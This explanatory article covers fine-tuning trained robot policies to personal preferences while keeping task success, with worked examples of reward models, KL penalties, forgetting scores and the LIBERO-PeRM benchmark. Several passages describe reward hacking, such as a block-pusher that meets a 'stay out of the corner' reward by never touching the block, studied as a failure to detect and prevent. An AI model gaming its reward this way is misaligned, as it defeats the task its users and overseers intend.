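# Fine-tuning a robot to personal preferences without losing its task competence

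## Changing how a trained robot works without losing what it can do

Fine-tuning a robot to a personal preference means giving extra training to a robot that can already do a task, so that it does the task the way one person wants. Suppose a robot has learned to push a T-shaped block across a table onto a marked target, and its owner asks it to keep its hand out of the bottom-right corner, where the coffee is. The block must still reach the target, and only the route should change. In *FDPP*, Chen, Jha and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to avoid a corner like this. But a robot can also obey the new rule perfectly while failing the task, by keeping its hand on the far side of the table and never touching the block.

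Requests like this come up wherever robots work close to people. In physical rehabilitation, for example, some patients want gentle assistance from a robot arm and others want firmer support (Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues, 2026, *TacStyle*). Teaching the whole task again for each person would take a lot of human effort, since one robust skill usually takes 100 to 200 human demonstrations, according to Chen and colleagues. Fine-tuning instead adjusts the trained model with a smaller amount of new data. The model before fine-tuning is called the original policy. Its core task competence is its ability to complete its task, which researchers usually measure by its success rate, the share of attempts that succeed.

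### Policies and where they come from

A policy is the trained model that turns what the robot sees, plus any instruction, into its next actions. It is written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. For the block-pusher, the state is an overhead camera image of the table and the action is the next position of the hand. A roll-out is one complete attempt at the task by a policy.

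Many of the policies that people want to personalise come from imitation learning. A person steers the robot through the task many times while a computer records each observation and the action the person took. Training then adjusts a neural network to give high probability to the recorded action when it receives the matching observation. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used 200 human demonstrations for its simulated block-pushing task. Nobody writes down the goal, which is only implicit in the demonstrations because they all end with the block on the target.

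When people demonstrate how to get behind a block, some go round it on the left and some on the right, and a network that averaged the two would drive the robot straight into the block. The diffusion policy of Chi and colleagues avoids this. During training, the computer adds random noise to a demonstrated sequence of actions, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy sequence and the camera image. At run time, the policy starts from pure noise and repeatedly predicts and removes noise until a usable sequence of hand positions remains. The robot carries out the first part of the sequence (eight steps worked best for most of their tasks), then takes a new image and plans again. Different random noise leads to different routes, so the trained policy went left and right about equally often but kept to one side in each run.

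A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a larger policy that also takes an instruction in words. Its builders usually start from a vision-language model, which has already learned to connect images with text, and train it further on robot demonstrations. These usually contain camera images, a sequence of actions and an instruction that states the goal (*LA4VLA*, 2026). *RT-2* (2023) was an early VLA, and *π0.7* (2026), by Ai, Amin and colleagues at the company Physical Intelligence, is a recent one. Some VLAs are a single network. Others, as *VLAMotor* (2026) describes, have a planning component that breaks the instruction into basic actions before a second component moves the arm. For personalisation, VLAs differ from diffusion policies mainly in that they do many tasks. Fine-tuning a diffusion policy puts at risk the one task it typically does, while training a VLA on one user's wish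 can also damage tasks that nobody thought to check.

### What counts as a preference

A preference is about how the robot does a task and doesn't change the task's goal. For a robot that puts mugs on tables, "put the mug on the table slowly" is a preference, whereas "put the mug in the sink" is a new task. A workable test is whether the old check for success still applies. Robledo and colleagues make the same distinction in their notation, π(a | s, θ), by giving the policy a second input, θ, for the style the user wants.

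Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-PeRM*, a simulated benchmark with 37 such preferences, sort them into three kinds according to the part of the behaviour they constrain. All three can apply to the task "put the mug on the table":

- A motion preference concerns how the arm moves. The user wants the robot to avoid a particular area of the table, so the hand and the mug have to stay clear of it throughout. Slowing down and moving in a straight line also belong here, as does the forbidden corner in the block-pushing case.
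- A skill preference concerns how the robot executes one step, such as a grasp or a placement. The user wants the handle to face outward, so the robot has to turn the mug as it sets it down. Picking an object up by its handle is another example.
- A user profile concerns which object or place the robot chooses. The user likes to protect table surfaces, so the robot puts the mug on a coaster.

Preferences based on user profiles come closest to being new tasks. To keep the goal constant, Li and colleagues had to word the task loosely enough that either choice completes it. They also had to add objects to scenes that did not offer the choice, such as a red object of the same category for a user who prefers red. If the original instruction had specified the blue mug, choosing the red one would be a failure. Whether such a wish counts as a preference therefore depends partly on how precisely the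 original task is worded. The distinction is clearer for motion and skill preferences, because the scene and the task instruction do not change.

### How a preference reaches the robot

A user can show the robot what to do, judge its attempts, or tell it in words. Demonstrations and physical corrections give the most detail, but they require effort and some expertise, as Robledo and colleagues point out. Comparisons require much less, since the user only picks the better of two clips or images. But each choice gives the robot very little information, so it needs many of them. Chen and colleagues used 1,024 labelled pairs for each preference.

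Stating a preference in words is easiest for the user but harder for the robot, which must have learned what movement a phrase refers to, normally from labeled demonstrations. Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, taught a VLA to respond to phrases such as "grasp low" by adding them to the instructions of the training demonstrations, with 100 demonstrations per option in each of eight tasks. Words are also imprecise. "A bit more pressure than before" does not specify a force, and two demonstrations labeled "firm" may differ noticeably. Robledo and colleagues address this by training the policy with a numerical style setting and having a language model choose the number, given labels for only the two ends of the scale.

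Comparisons also differ from labels because they rank one behaviour above another, so a robot that has learned the ranking will tend towards one way of working. A label such as "grasp low" names a style, and Hong and colleagues observe that "grasp high" is equally correct when a user asks for it. A robot that has learned these names can therefore switch between several styles.

### From comparisons to a reward

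Comparisons cannot steer a robot directly, since the user is not there to judge every movement during training. A reward model stands in for the user. It is a network that takes a piece of behaviour and outputs a number, higher for behaviour the user would prefer. The usual way to train one from comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the probability of each answer to the difference between two rewards:

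P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Here r(A) is the reward model's score for A. Take two images of the table, one with the hand outside the forbidden corner and one with the hand inside it:

With scores of 1 for outside and −1 for inside, the probability that outside is preferred is 2.718 / (2.718 + 0.368) ≈ 0.88. Scores of 11 and 9 give the same probability.

Training lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the user's actual answer. If the user picked the image with the hand outside, the loss is −ln 0.88, or about 0.13. If the user picked the other image, the loss is about 2.13, and training moves the two scores towards each other and eventually past each other. As the second line of the example shows, the method is limited because comparisons determine only the differences between scores, not whether either behaviour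 is good.

The kind of comparison a user makes also limits what the reward model can learn. Chen and colleagues asked about single moments, which is enough for "stay out of the corner" but not for "move slowly", because a single image cannot show an arm's speed. In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) instead compared segments of behaviour, 50 time steps long in their simulations, and added up the reward over each segment before putting it into the formula.

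Reinforcement learning then changes the policy. The robot performs roll-outs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to high scores more likely.

### Measuring and limiting the change

Since the original policy can do the task, one natural precaution is to discourage the fine-tuned policy from moving far away from it. That requires a measure of distance between policies, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In words, it is the average, over the actions the new policy takes, of the logarithm of how much more probable each action is under the new policy than under the original:

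KL(new ‖ original) = sum over actions of p_new × ln(p_new / p_original)

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. Suppose the robot can go round the block on the left or on the right. If the original policy chose each half the time and the fine-tuned policy always goes left, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the original policy went left 99% of the time and the fine-tuned policy goes left half the time, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01), or about 1.61. In these examples, dropping a common action increases the divergence less than taking a rare action half the time.

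A KL penalty subtracts a multiple of this number from the reward. The penalty is small when the fine-tuned policy chooses among routes the original policy already took and large when it takes new ones, so it suits some preferences better than others. Because the penalty also contains no information about the task, it is the same for a given shift in probabilities whether the arm is in mid-air, where the shift may be harmless, or closing on a handle, where it may spoil the grasp.

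Another precaution is to restrict which parts of the network can change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a layer's original weight matrix W fixed, adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A, and trains only those two. In the reward model of Marta and colleagues, a matrix between two hidden layers has 256 rows and 256 columns, or 65,536 weights. At the rank they used, 16, B and A together have 8,192. B starts at zero, so the network initially behaves exactly as before, and removing the added matrices later restores the original. LoRA works on policies as well as reward models, and Li and colleagues used it to fine-tune a VLA. It does not guarantee that a skill survives, because the added matrices alter the layer's output, and even a small change to the weights can change the robot's behaviour substantially.

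### Why the old skill is at risk

The data or reward used for fine-tuning usually describes the preference and contains little about the task. In the block-pushing case, the reward model was trained on judgements about the hand's position, so it does not reward moving the block. According to Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning can make the policy forget its original objective because the reward does not include that objective.

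Marta and colleagues give a similar example with a robot that closes a drawer. They fine-tuned the reward model on 200 synthetic comparisons that favoured closing the drawer from the right over closing it from the left. The model then gave high reward only in a narrow region of the robot's possible behaviour. A policy trained on it avoids the left side of the drawer, but it might push the table from the right. The comparisons were only about the side of approach, so the model didn't learn from them that the drawer has to close.

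How much fine-tuning harms a robot's competence depends on the preference and on the form of the data. A robot rewarded for stacking blocks squarely also learns part of what makes a stack stand up, whereas one rewarded for staying out of a corner learns nothing comparable. Demonstrations do less harm than comparisons, because someone who demonstrates picking up a mug by the handle and putting it on the table shows the task along with the preference. But a user will record only a few demonstrations, from a few starting positions, and the original policy had to handle many more.

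One way to preserve the robot's competence is to keep rewarding the task during fine-tuning. A policy trained by imitation may have no task reward, since imitation learning doesn't require one, so someone would have to write it and find a way for the robot to detect success on a real table. Another option is to mix in the original training data, though Marta and colleagues caution that assuming access to it may be unrealistic.

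Hong and colleagues had the opposite problem. Their VLA could already follow preferences, and they fine-tuned it on new tasks using demonstrations that included the task instruction but no preference label. Before this fine-tuning, the policy followed the user's preference in 80% and 88% of attempts on two new tasks, though it completed the tasks less often than it did afterwards. Fine-tuning reduced preference following to 52% and 50%. Each preference had only two options, so these rates were close to chance and the preference command had lost nearly all its effect. When a recognition network supplied the missing labels, preference following stayed at 83% and 90%. Shuffling those labels among the demonstrations reduced it to about the same level as having no labels, which is good evidence that the missing information caused the loss, rather than the extra training itself.

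## Three ways a robot loses competence during personalisation

When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their block-pusher to keep out of the corner, its success rate fell from 98% to 90%. A drop like this can have three causes, which may also occur together:

- Forgetting happens when training changes the policy's behaviour in situations that the new data do not cover. A robot that learns to pick up mugs by the handle may become worse at picking up bowls.
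- Overoptimisation happens when the reward leaves out the task or scores it wrongly, so that the policy earns more reward while doing the task less well. A block-pusher that parks its hand on the far side of the table is an example.
- Real conflict means that the preferred way is harder or slower for any policy. The detour round the corner takes longer, so more attempts run out of time.

The cause matters because the remedies differ. Mixing in the original demonstrations helps against forgetting but doesn't shorten the detour. A KL penalty can slow overoptimisation, but it doesn't correct the faulty reward.

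### Forgetting

A neural network uses the same weights in every situation, so an update that makes an action more likely for one camera image also shifts the actions for other images. Training corrects this shift only for images in the training data.

The missing situations can belong to the same task that the robot is practising. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) gave a simulated arm four jobs to do in a row: hammer in a nail, push an object, remove a bolt from a wall, and push an object round a wall. The original policy could do only the last two. Reinforcement learning on the whole sequence left it no better than a policy trained from scratch, because it lost the later skills while it was still practising the earlier ones. When the researchers added a penalty for departing from the original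 policy's actions in stored situations from the later jobs, the arm completed all four in 80% of attempts. This shows that one policy can do all four jobs, so forgetting is the best explanation for the first result.

A preference about how the arm approaches an object could cause the same kind of loss. While the robot is learning the new approach, it may seldom get as far as grasping the object, and its grasping may get worse.

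Forgetting can also affect other tasks. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned OpenVLA, a VLA with 7 billion parameters, to pick up a can in simulation, then tested it on opening and closing drawers. At similar performance on the can, the policy lost more of its skill with drawers after supervised training on examples than after reinforcement learning. They attribute this to reinforcement learning changing the policy less. The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured only on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% with language models.

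The link between divergence and forgetting looks weaker in *Retaining by Doing* (2025). The paper reports a correlation of 0.52 for language models, which means divergence accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. It also reports cases where a larger divergence did not bring more forgetting. None of these figures comes from a robot. Divergence is useful as a warning, but it can't replace a test of the old skills.

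### Overoptimisation and the limits of a KL penalty

*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes overoptimisation, which it also calls "reward hacking", as optimising an imperfect reward so much that performance on the true objective suffers. The paper studies image generators, whose pictures can lose fidelity as the reward climbs. The block-pusher's reward left out the task, but a reward that includes the task can still score it wrongly. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied a reward model that gave a robot high scores for opening the wrong drawer.

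The usual precaution is a KL penalty, so that training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original policy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the policy that does this best:

new probability = original probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues applied the formula to whole texts from a language model, and Luo and colleagues applied it to whole robot roll-outs.

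*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof that rewrites the quantity training maximises as β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence between the trained policy and the policy in the formula. The term β ln Z is the same for every trained policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum comes when the two policies are equal.

Suppose the original policy succeeds in 90% of attempts and meets the preference in 15%: 10% of attempts do both, 80% only succeed, 5% only meet the preference, and 5% do neither. The reward is 1 for meeting the preference and 0 otherwise, and 1/β = ln 10, so exp(reward/β) is 10 for attempts that meet the preference and 1 for the rest. Multiplying the original percentages by these factors gives weights of 100, 80, 50 and 5, which add up to 235. The new success rate is 180/235, or 76.6%.

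If the reward instead gives one point for the task and one for the preference, the weights are 1,000, 800, 50 and 5, and the success rate is 1,800/1,855, or 97.0%. The table shows both results and how the first changes as β approaches zero.

| Outcome | Original policy | Preference rewarded, 1/β = ln 10 | Preference rewarded, β near zero | Task and preference rewarded, 1/β = ln 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
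| Success, preference met | 10% | 42.6% | 66.7% | 53.9% |
| Success, preference not met | 80% | 34.0% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Failure, preference met | 5% | 21.3% | 33.3% | 2.7% |
| Failure, preference not met | 5% | 2.1% | 0% | 0.3% |
| All successes | 90% | 76.6% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
| All attempts that meet the preference | 15% | 63.8% | 100% | 56.6% |

The two policies trained with 1/β = ln 10 both have a KL divergence of about 0.62 from the original. However, the policy rewarded only for preference fails in nearly a quarter of its attempts, while the one also rewarded for the task fails in 3%. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, and the reward determines the direction. Adding the task to the reward lowers preference satisfaction from 63.8% to 56.6%, but the whole drop is in failed attempts. The share of attempts that succeed in the preferred way rises from 42.6% to 53.9%.

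Success falls under the first reward because only two thirds of the original attempts that met the preference succeeded, compared with 90% overall. As β shrinks, the success rate falls towards two thirds. If attempts that met the preference had succeeded more often than the rest, the same reward would have raised success. This may have happened in the block-stacking task of Chen and colleagues, where rewarding a closely centred stack raised success from 88% to 92% and rewarding squarely aligned blocks raised it to 96%.

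In the example, even a very weak penalty keeps successes and failures in their original two-to-one ratio among the attempts that meet the preference. With no penalty, every mixture of the two earns the same reward, so training could end with a policy that always fails.

A stronger penalty would keep the success rate closer to 90%, but the robot would satisfy the user's preferences less well. Similarly, Luo and colleagues found that when their reward model rewarded a mistake during training, gentler optimisation slowed the mistake's growth but did not stop it.

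The example isolates overoptimisation. There is no real conflict in it, since the original policy already managed both things in 10% of its attempts, and there is no forgetting, since it has no other situations in which behaviour could change. It also makes some assumptions that real training does not meet:

- The reward scores every attempt correctly, and training finds the exact optimum.
- The policy controls the outcome. This is reasonable for a language model, which produces every word of its text, but a robot cannot decide whether a block slips.
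- Training only makes existing behaviours more or less common. Fine-tuning can also create new behaviour, such as a better detour, and for this reason Luo and colleagues treat the formula as a first-order description when training can change the whole network.

### Real conflict

The block-pusher's detour raised the average length of an attempt from 58 steps to 120, with a cut-off at 200. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to the longer route, which is plausible because a slower robot has less time to correct a bad push. But the reward they used also left out the task, so overoptimisation may account for part of the eight-point drop.

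In other cases the conflict is built into the request. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey, describes a humanoid robot that has to follow movement commands and also yield when something pushes against it. The more it yields, the less exactly it can follow the commands. The method it describes trains one policy that takes the relative weights of these two objectives as an input. A user can then change the balance without retraining, but the trade-off remains.

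Li and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which the preference is incompatible with the task. Their VLA completed the task and ignored the preference in 33.3% of attempts, followed the preference and failed the task in 29.2%, and did neither in 37.5%. The incompatibility made it impossible to do both, but it doesn't explain the attempts that did neither, since a policy could have done one or the other every time.

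### Where researchers run the causes together

Wołczyk et al. and Shenfeld et al. write about forgetting. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026), a study of robots that fold clothes the way a user likes, also discusses forgetting and reports that its best methods retain knowledge from the original policy. Zhang et al. and Luo et al. write about overoptimisation.

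Chen and colleagues treat overoptimisation and forgetting as a single risk, "over-fitting to the reward and forgetting the original task objective", and propose a KL penalty to reduce it. By the definitions used here, most of that risk is overoptimisation, because a policy could keep all its pushing skill and still get more reward by not pushing.

Marta and colleagues also combine both ideas. They list catastrophic forgetting among the results of fitting a reward too closely to a few situations, and they use their own term, "catastrophic reward forgetting", for forgetting inside the reward model. In their drawer example, the reward model loses the requirement that the drawer close, which leads the policy to overoptimise the damaged reward.

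The overlap exists partly because a KL penalty can help with both problems. Shenfeld and colleagues note that practitioners used the penalty with language models to keep training stable and prevent reward hacking, and then noticed that it also reduced forgetting.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways fine-tuning can go wrong. Either the target is bad, or training fails to reach a good target. In overoptimisation the target is bad, which is why even perfect training in the example produced only 76.6% success. Forgetting is a failure to reach the target. When every attempt at a task earns the same reward, the formula leaves the original probabilities unchanged, so any loss of skill on that task comes from the training.

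### Telling the causes apart

The simplest test for forgetting is to run the fine-tuned policy without asking for the preference. Li and colleagues trained a VLA on ordinary tasks and then on preferences. It completed only 52% of tasks when they requested no preference. When they trained the same model on a mixture of both kinds of data, it completed 91%. One policy could therefore learn both, and training in sequence had caused most of the loss.

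A block-pushing robot with no instruction input can't be told to ignore the preference. The closest test is to start it from positions where the original policy never went near the corner. If it now fails from those positions while taking much the same route as before, forgetting is the likely cause.

According to *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026), existing evaluations systematically overestimate how well VLAs resist forgetting, so a good result on this test in simulation needs checking on a real arm. A bad result may also look worse than it is. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), a few more training steps on an old task quickly restored skills that had seemed lost, so some of the knowledge was evidently still in the network.

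A second test is to personalise the robot without changing its original weights. For instance, the original policy could propose several action sequences, and the robot could carry out the one with the highest reward. If the robot regains its competence, changes to the weights probably caused the loss. Otherwise, the likely cause is the reward or a real conflict between the preference and the task.

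Luo and colleagues froze a diffusion policy and trained a small selector to choose the random noise it started from. The robot still acted on the wrong object more often after 11 of 20 training runs, and in two of those runs its success rate also fell. Forgetting in the policy cannot explain this, because the policy had not changed.

LoRA's added matrices can change the output in any situation, so LoRA does not count as freezing here. Li and colleagues used LoRA for the VLA that fell to 52%.

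Plotting reward and success together over the course of training reveals overoptimisation. Typically, reward keeps rising while success falls. If both fall, something else has gone wrong. Success has to be measured independently of the reward, for example by the position of the block in the simulator or the judgement of a person watching. Where no such measure exists, Zhang and colleagues score the results with reward functions that were not used in training.

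This test can miss a particular mistake that becomes more common while overall success rises, as happened for Luo and colleagues. It also can't distinguish a real conflict from overoptimisation when the reward covers only the preference, because a policy that takes the detour more often earns more reward and runs out of time more often in both cases. Adding the task to the reward helps to tell them apart. In the four-outcome example, doing so raises success from 76.6% to 97.0%, which shows that the problem was the reward.

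To test for a real conflict, researchers can train a policy on both objectives from the start, with plenty of data for each, and see how well it does. A good result rules out a conflict, but a poor one is harder to interpret, because the training may have been inadequate. For example, Li and colleagues used mixed training that preserved ordinary skills, but their model reached only 67% success on tasks with motion preferences, such as speeding up or avoiding an area. The same model reached 90% when they trained it on preferences alone, so most of the shortfall came from the training rather than from the preferences making the tasks harder.

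A single run is therefore weak evidence. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best combinations of old and new skill that supervised training and reinforcement learning could each reach. Reinforcement learning kept more of the old skill at the same level of new skill, which shows that the extra loss under supervised training was avoidable.

The equivalent for the block-pusher would be to train new policies on many demonstrations that avoid the corner and still bring the block to the target. If the best of these policies also reached only about 90%, the detour would probably explain the whole drop. If one reached 98%, the fine-tuning would be the cause.

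## Measuring task success and preference satisfaction

The tests for forgetting, overoptimisation and real conflict all compare success rates, so they require a fair measurement of the original policy's success rate. The best time to take this measurement is before fine-tuning, with the same starting positions and time limit that will later be used to test the fine-tuned policy.

### What to measure, in order

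A full evaluation has six parts:

1. The original policy's success rate, with no preference requested.
2. The fine-tuned policy's success rate with the preference requested.
3. The fine-tuned policy's success rate without the request, if the policy takes instructions.
4. Preference satisfaction for both policies, on every attempt.
5. The length of the attempts.
6. The same measurements in layouts that are absent from the fine-tuning data.

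Evaluators need to measure preference satisfaction for the original policy as well as the fine-tuned one, because the original may meet the preference by accident. In the four-outcome example, the original policy did so in 15% of attempts, so a fine-tuned policy that meets the preference in 64% has gained 49 percentage points. Evaluators must also include failed attempts, because if they scored only successes, they would have nothing to score for a block-pushing robot that leaves its hand far from the corner.

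A success rate doesn't show which step of a task failed. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a team at the Toyota Research Institute had evaluators answer yes-or-no questions about each step, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. If fine-tuning for a gentler grip lowers success, answers like these show whether the robot now misses the object or drops it after grasping it.

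The Toyota team also guarded against bias on real robots. For each starting position, an evaluator ran all the policies in random order without knowing which was which. The evaluator used an image of the intended scene, laid over the live camera view, to put the objects back in the same places. Other people re-checked about 27% of nearly 2,700 attempts and found a discrepancy of 2.3% in the recorded successes. Blind evaluation probably matters even more for preferences such as "gently", where the score depends on someone's judgement.

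Attempt length should be recorded separately from success, because a time limit can count a slow attempt as a failure. All of the Toyota team's policies turned a mug upright more often on a real robot than in simulation, although the team had expected the opposite. A person decided when to stop each attempt on the real robot, while the simulator stopped at a fixed time. When the researchers applied the simulator's limit to the real attempts, the success rate fell to a similarly low level. A robot that has learned to move slowly will have the same problem. One solution is to give the policies from before and after fine-tuning the same generous limit, then count how many attempts also succeeded within the original limit.

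Attempts that run out of time raise the average length, so it can overstate how long successful attempts take. If the block-pusher's averages of 58 and 120 steps include failed attempts, and those all ran to the 200-step cut-off, its successful attempts took about 55 and 111 steps on average. The detour itself would then have doubled the length of successful attempts.

An attempt can also time out because the robot never started moving. The Toyota team fine-tuned one model to turn a cup upside down in simulation, and in 89 of 200 attempts the arm did not leave its initial pose. The model succeeded in 33.5% of attempts, well below its rate before fine-tuning. Evaluators have to watch the recordings to tell this failure from a robot that is merely slow.

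Unseen layouts matter because a policy can do well in a familiar scene for the wrong reasons. Jiang, Tan and colleagues audited *LIBERO* (2023), a simulated benchmark for robots that learn one task after another, in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026). They trained a small network that could not read instructions and instead received a learned code for each task. It succeeded in 92% to 100% of attempts on the four sets of tasks, within one percentage point of the best published result on three of them. A high LIBERO score is therefore weak evidence that a policy understands instructions.

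The same audit covered CALVIN, a benchmark that always tests with the blocks in the same places. When Jiang and colleagues moved the blocks elsewhere within the range used in training, one policy's average fell from 4.17 completed tasks out of five to 3.14. A robot personalised in one kitchen could likewise perform well there but fail more often after someone moves the table. Li and colleagues found much lower success and satisfaction when they tested a fine-tuned VLA in new layouts.

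*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) argues that the sample size for claims about unseen objects is the number of objects tested, not the number of attempts. The same reasoning applies to layouts. A hundred attempts in one new kitchen give a precise success rate for that kitchen but very little information about how the robot would do in another.

### The forgetting score

Research on continual learning, in which a model learns tasks in sequence, has a standard measure of what it loses. *Continual World* (2021) defines it for a simulated robot arm:

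forgetting = success rate just after training on a task − success rate on that task after all training

The arm learned 20 tasks in sequence. With ordinary fine-tuning, the average forgetting score was 0.73 and the average final success rate was 5%, so the policy had succeeded in about 78% of attempts just after learning each task.

The forgetting score is misleading without the success rates, because a policy that never learned a task also gets a low score. One method in the benchmark, which stored all the data from earlier tasks and kept training on it, had a forgetting score of only 0.07 but a final success rate of 12%.

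Other papers define the forgetting score differently. LIBERO's version, written out in *Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning* (2026), averages the loss over every later stage of training. Suppose a policy opens a drawer in 90% of attempts right after learning the task, 50% after learning the next task and 85% after learning the last. The forgetting score is 5 points by the first definition and 22.5 by LIBERO's. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* reverses the sign and calls the result backward transfer. It reports −81.0 for a real arm that learned five tasks in sequence, which is a loss of 81 points on a 100-point scale that gives credit for partial progress.

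LIBERO also takes its starting figure from the best of several saved versions of the policy. If that version is chosen and scored on the same attempts, its score is partly luck, and some of the later drop is not forgetting. Scoring the chosen version on new attempts avoids this problem.

For a robot that someone personalises once, the forgetting score is the original policy's success rate minus the fine-tuned policy's success rate with no preference requested. Nobody can switch off the block-pusher's preference, so its fall from 98% to 90% does not isolate forgetting.

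### How LIBERO-PeRM works

LIBERO-PeRM extends LIBERO to preferences. Each of its 312 tasks combines an instruction, a scene and a goal with one preference condition, which can be "no preference". The 37 single preferences consist of 8 motion preferences, 14 skill preferences and 15 user profiles. Li and colleagues use 100 tasks to test how well single preferences are learned, 100 to test the effect of more data and more layouts, 64 to test pairs of preferences, and 48 to test conflicts. They also rewrite some prompts so that the preference is only implied. For example, if a mug has just come out of the microwave, the robot should work out that it must take the mug by the handle.

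The demonstrations come in pairs, with and without the preference. A person demonstrated each new skill once, and a motion planner generated many variations from random starting positions. Since motion and skill preferences leave the scene and the task instruction unchanged, only the preference sentence indicates which way the robot should work. This partly closes the loophole that Jiang and colleagues found, because a policy that ignores the words can't perform the task both ways. *RoboFollow* (2026) also pairs shared scenes with several task instructions, for a similar reason. A policy could still treat each preference sentence as a fixed code, so the prompts that only imply the preference are a better test of understanding.

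Scoring depends on the type of preference. For motion preferences, software measures the recorded path, such as its distance from the stove. For skill preferences, the software examines key moments of the attempt, and a vision-language model checks images for details such as where the gripper touched the mug. For user profiles, the software checks which objects the robot handled. Each attempt gets a label of 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1.

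For continuous quantities such as speed, Li and colleagues set the boundaries between labels using trajectory statistics and human inspection. "Slow" therefore means slow by the benchmark's standard, and an individual user might set the boundary elsewhere. Human reviewers initially disagreed on 11.8% of the demonstrations and labels they checked, and settled those cases together.

The satisfaction score for N attempts is:

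satisfaction = (1/N) × sum over attempts of [success × label]

Success is 1 if the robot completed the task and 0 if it did not, so a failed attempt adds nothing to the satisfaction score, however well it met the preference. For example, if four attempts are a success with label 1, a success with label 1/4, a success with label 0, and a failure with label 1, the score is (1 + 1/4 + 0 + 0)/4, or 31.25%.

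### Separating satisfaction from success

Under this formula, a robot earns no credit for keeping clear of the stove if it never touches the mug. But a low score can then come from either ignoring the preference or failing the task. Dividing satisfaction by the success rate separates the two causes, because it gives the average label among successful attempts. For the four attempts above, that average is 31.25/75, or about 42%.

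In the four-outcome example, adding the task to the reward raised the share of attempts that succeeded in the preferred way from 42.6% to 53.9%. LIBERO-PeRM's formula would give an 11-point gain in satisfaction. But the preferred way accounts for 55.6% of the successes in both cases, so the whole gain comes from fewer failures.

The divided score can rise just because a policy now fails from the starting positions where it used to ignore the preference. It also leaves out the failures that expose overoptimisation. A thorough evaluation therefore reports the success rate, satisfaction among successes, and satisfaction over all attempts. For the policy rewarded only for the preference, these are 76.6%, 55.6% and 63.8%.

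### What policies score without preference training

Li and colleagues first tested six VLAs that had no training on preferences. π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, did best, completing 97.6% of tasks when the prompt stated no preference. The table gives the results for motion and skill preferences, with the divided score added.

| Policy | Motion: success | Motion: satisfaction | Motion: satisfaction ÷ success | Skill: success | Skill: satisfaction | Skill: satisfaction ÷ success |
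|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.5% | 24.38% | 25% | 100% | 25.0% | 25% |
| π0-fast | 80.0% | 27.6% | 35% | 73.1% | 18.3% | 25% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 90.0% | 20.7% | 23% | 76.9% | 11.5% | 15% |
| UniVLA | 90.0% | 10.2% | 11% | 71.8% | 3.6% | 5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 70.0% | 7.3% | 10% | 64.1% | 3.2% | 5% |
| SmolVLA | 16.7% | 4.2% | 25% | 0% | 0% | – |

On motion preferences, π0.5's satisfaction score is almost six times SmolVLA's. The two scores are the same when each is divided by the model's task success rate, so the gap comes entirely from how often the models complete the task.

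Li and colleagues conclude that π0.5 completes tasks while ignoring preferences. Its satisfaction is exactly a quarter of its success rate for both kinds of preference, as it would be if every successful attempt were labeled 1/4. Other policies that ignore the preference may not score 25%, though. Neither the paper nor its appendix gives a baseline for such policies, and UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT score far below 25%, so a successful attempt can evidently be labeled lower than 1/4.

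A single baseline is unlikely to work for every policy, because the score of a policy that ignores preferences depends on how it usually behaves. A robot that usually moves slowly does well on "slow down" and badly on "speed up", and the benchmark includes both. An evaluator can find a policy's baseline by running it with no preference in the prompt and scoring those attempts against each preference. Li and colleagues report only task success for their no-preference attempts, so it isn't clear whether the 35% that π0-fast reached on motion preferences reflects a response to the request or just the way it usually moves.

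With user profiles, π0.5 scored 19.12% on both success and satisfaction. The two scores were equal for all six policies, which suggests that an attempt rarely counted as a success unless the robot chose the object or place that suited the profile. This isn't a strict rule, since some fine-tuned policies do show a gap between the two, but the fall from 97.6% to 19.12% probably reflects wrong choices more than lost skill. Because the two scores are equal, dividing satisfaction by success gives 100%, which is not a useful measure of whether π0.5 follows user profiles.

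### Scoring a conflict

The results of the conflict test, in which the preference was incompatible with the task, also depend on a scoring choice. Li and colleagues gave priority to the task, so they counted only the 33.3% of attempts that followed the task as successes. The 29.2% that followed the preference scored zero, as did the 37.5% that followed neither.

For a preference about speed, most users would probably agree with that priority. But if the preference is to stay away from a hot stove, some would rather the robot leave the task undone. Reporting the three shares separately, as Li and colleagues do, lets readers apply their own priority. But the difference between the first two shares is too small to interpret. The three shares are consistent with 8, 7 and 9 attempts out of 24, although Li and colleagues don't state the total.

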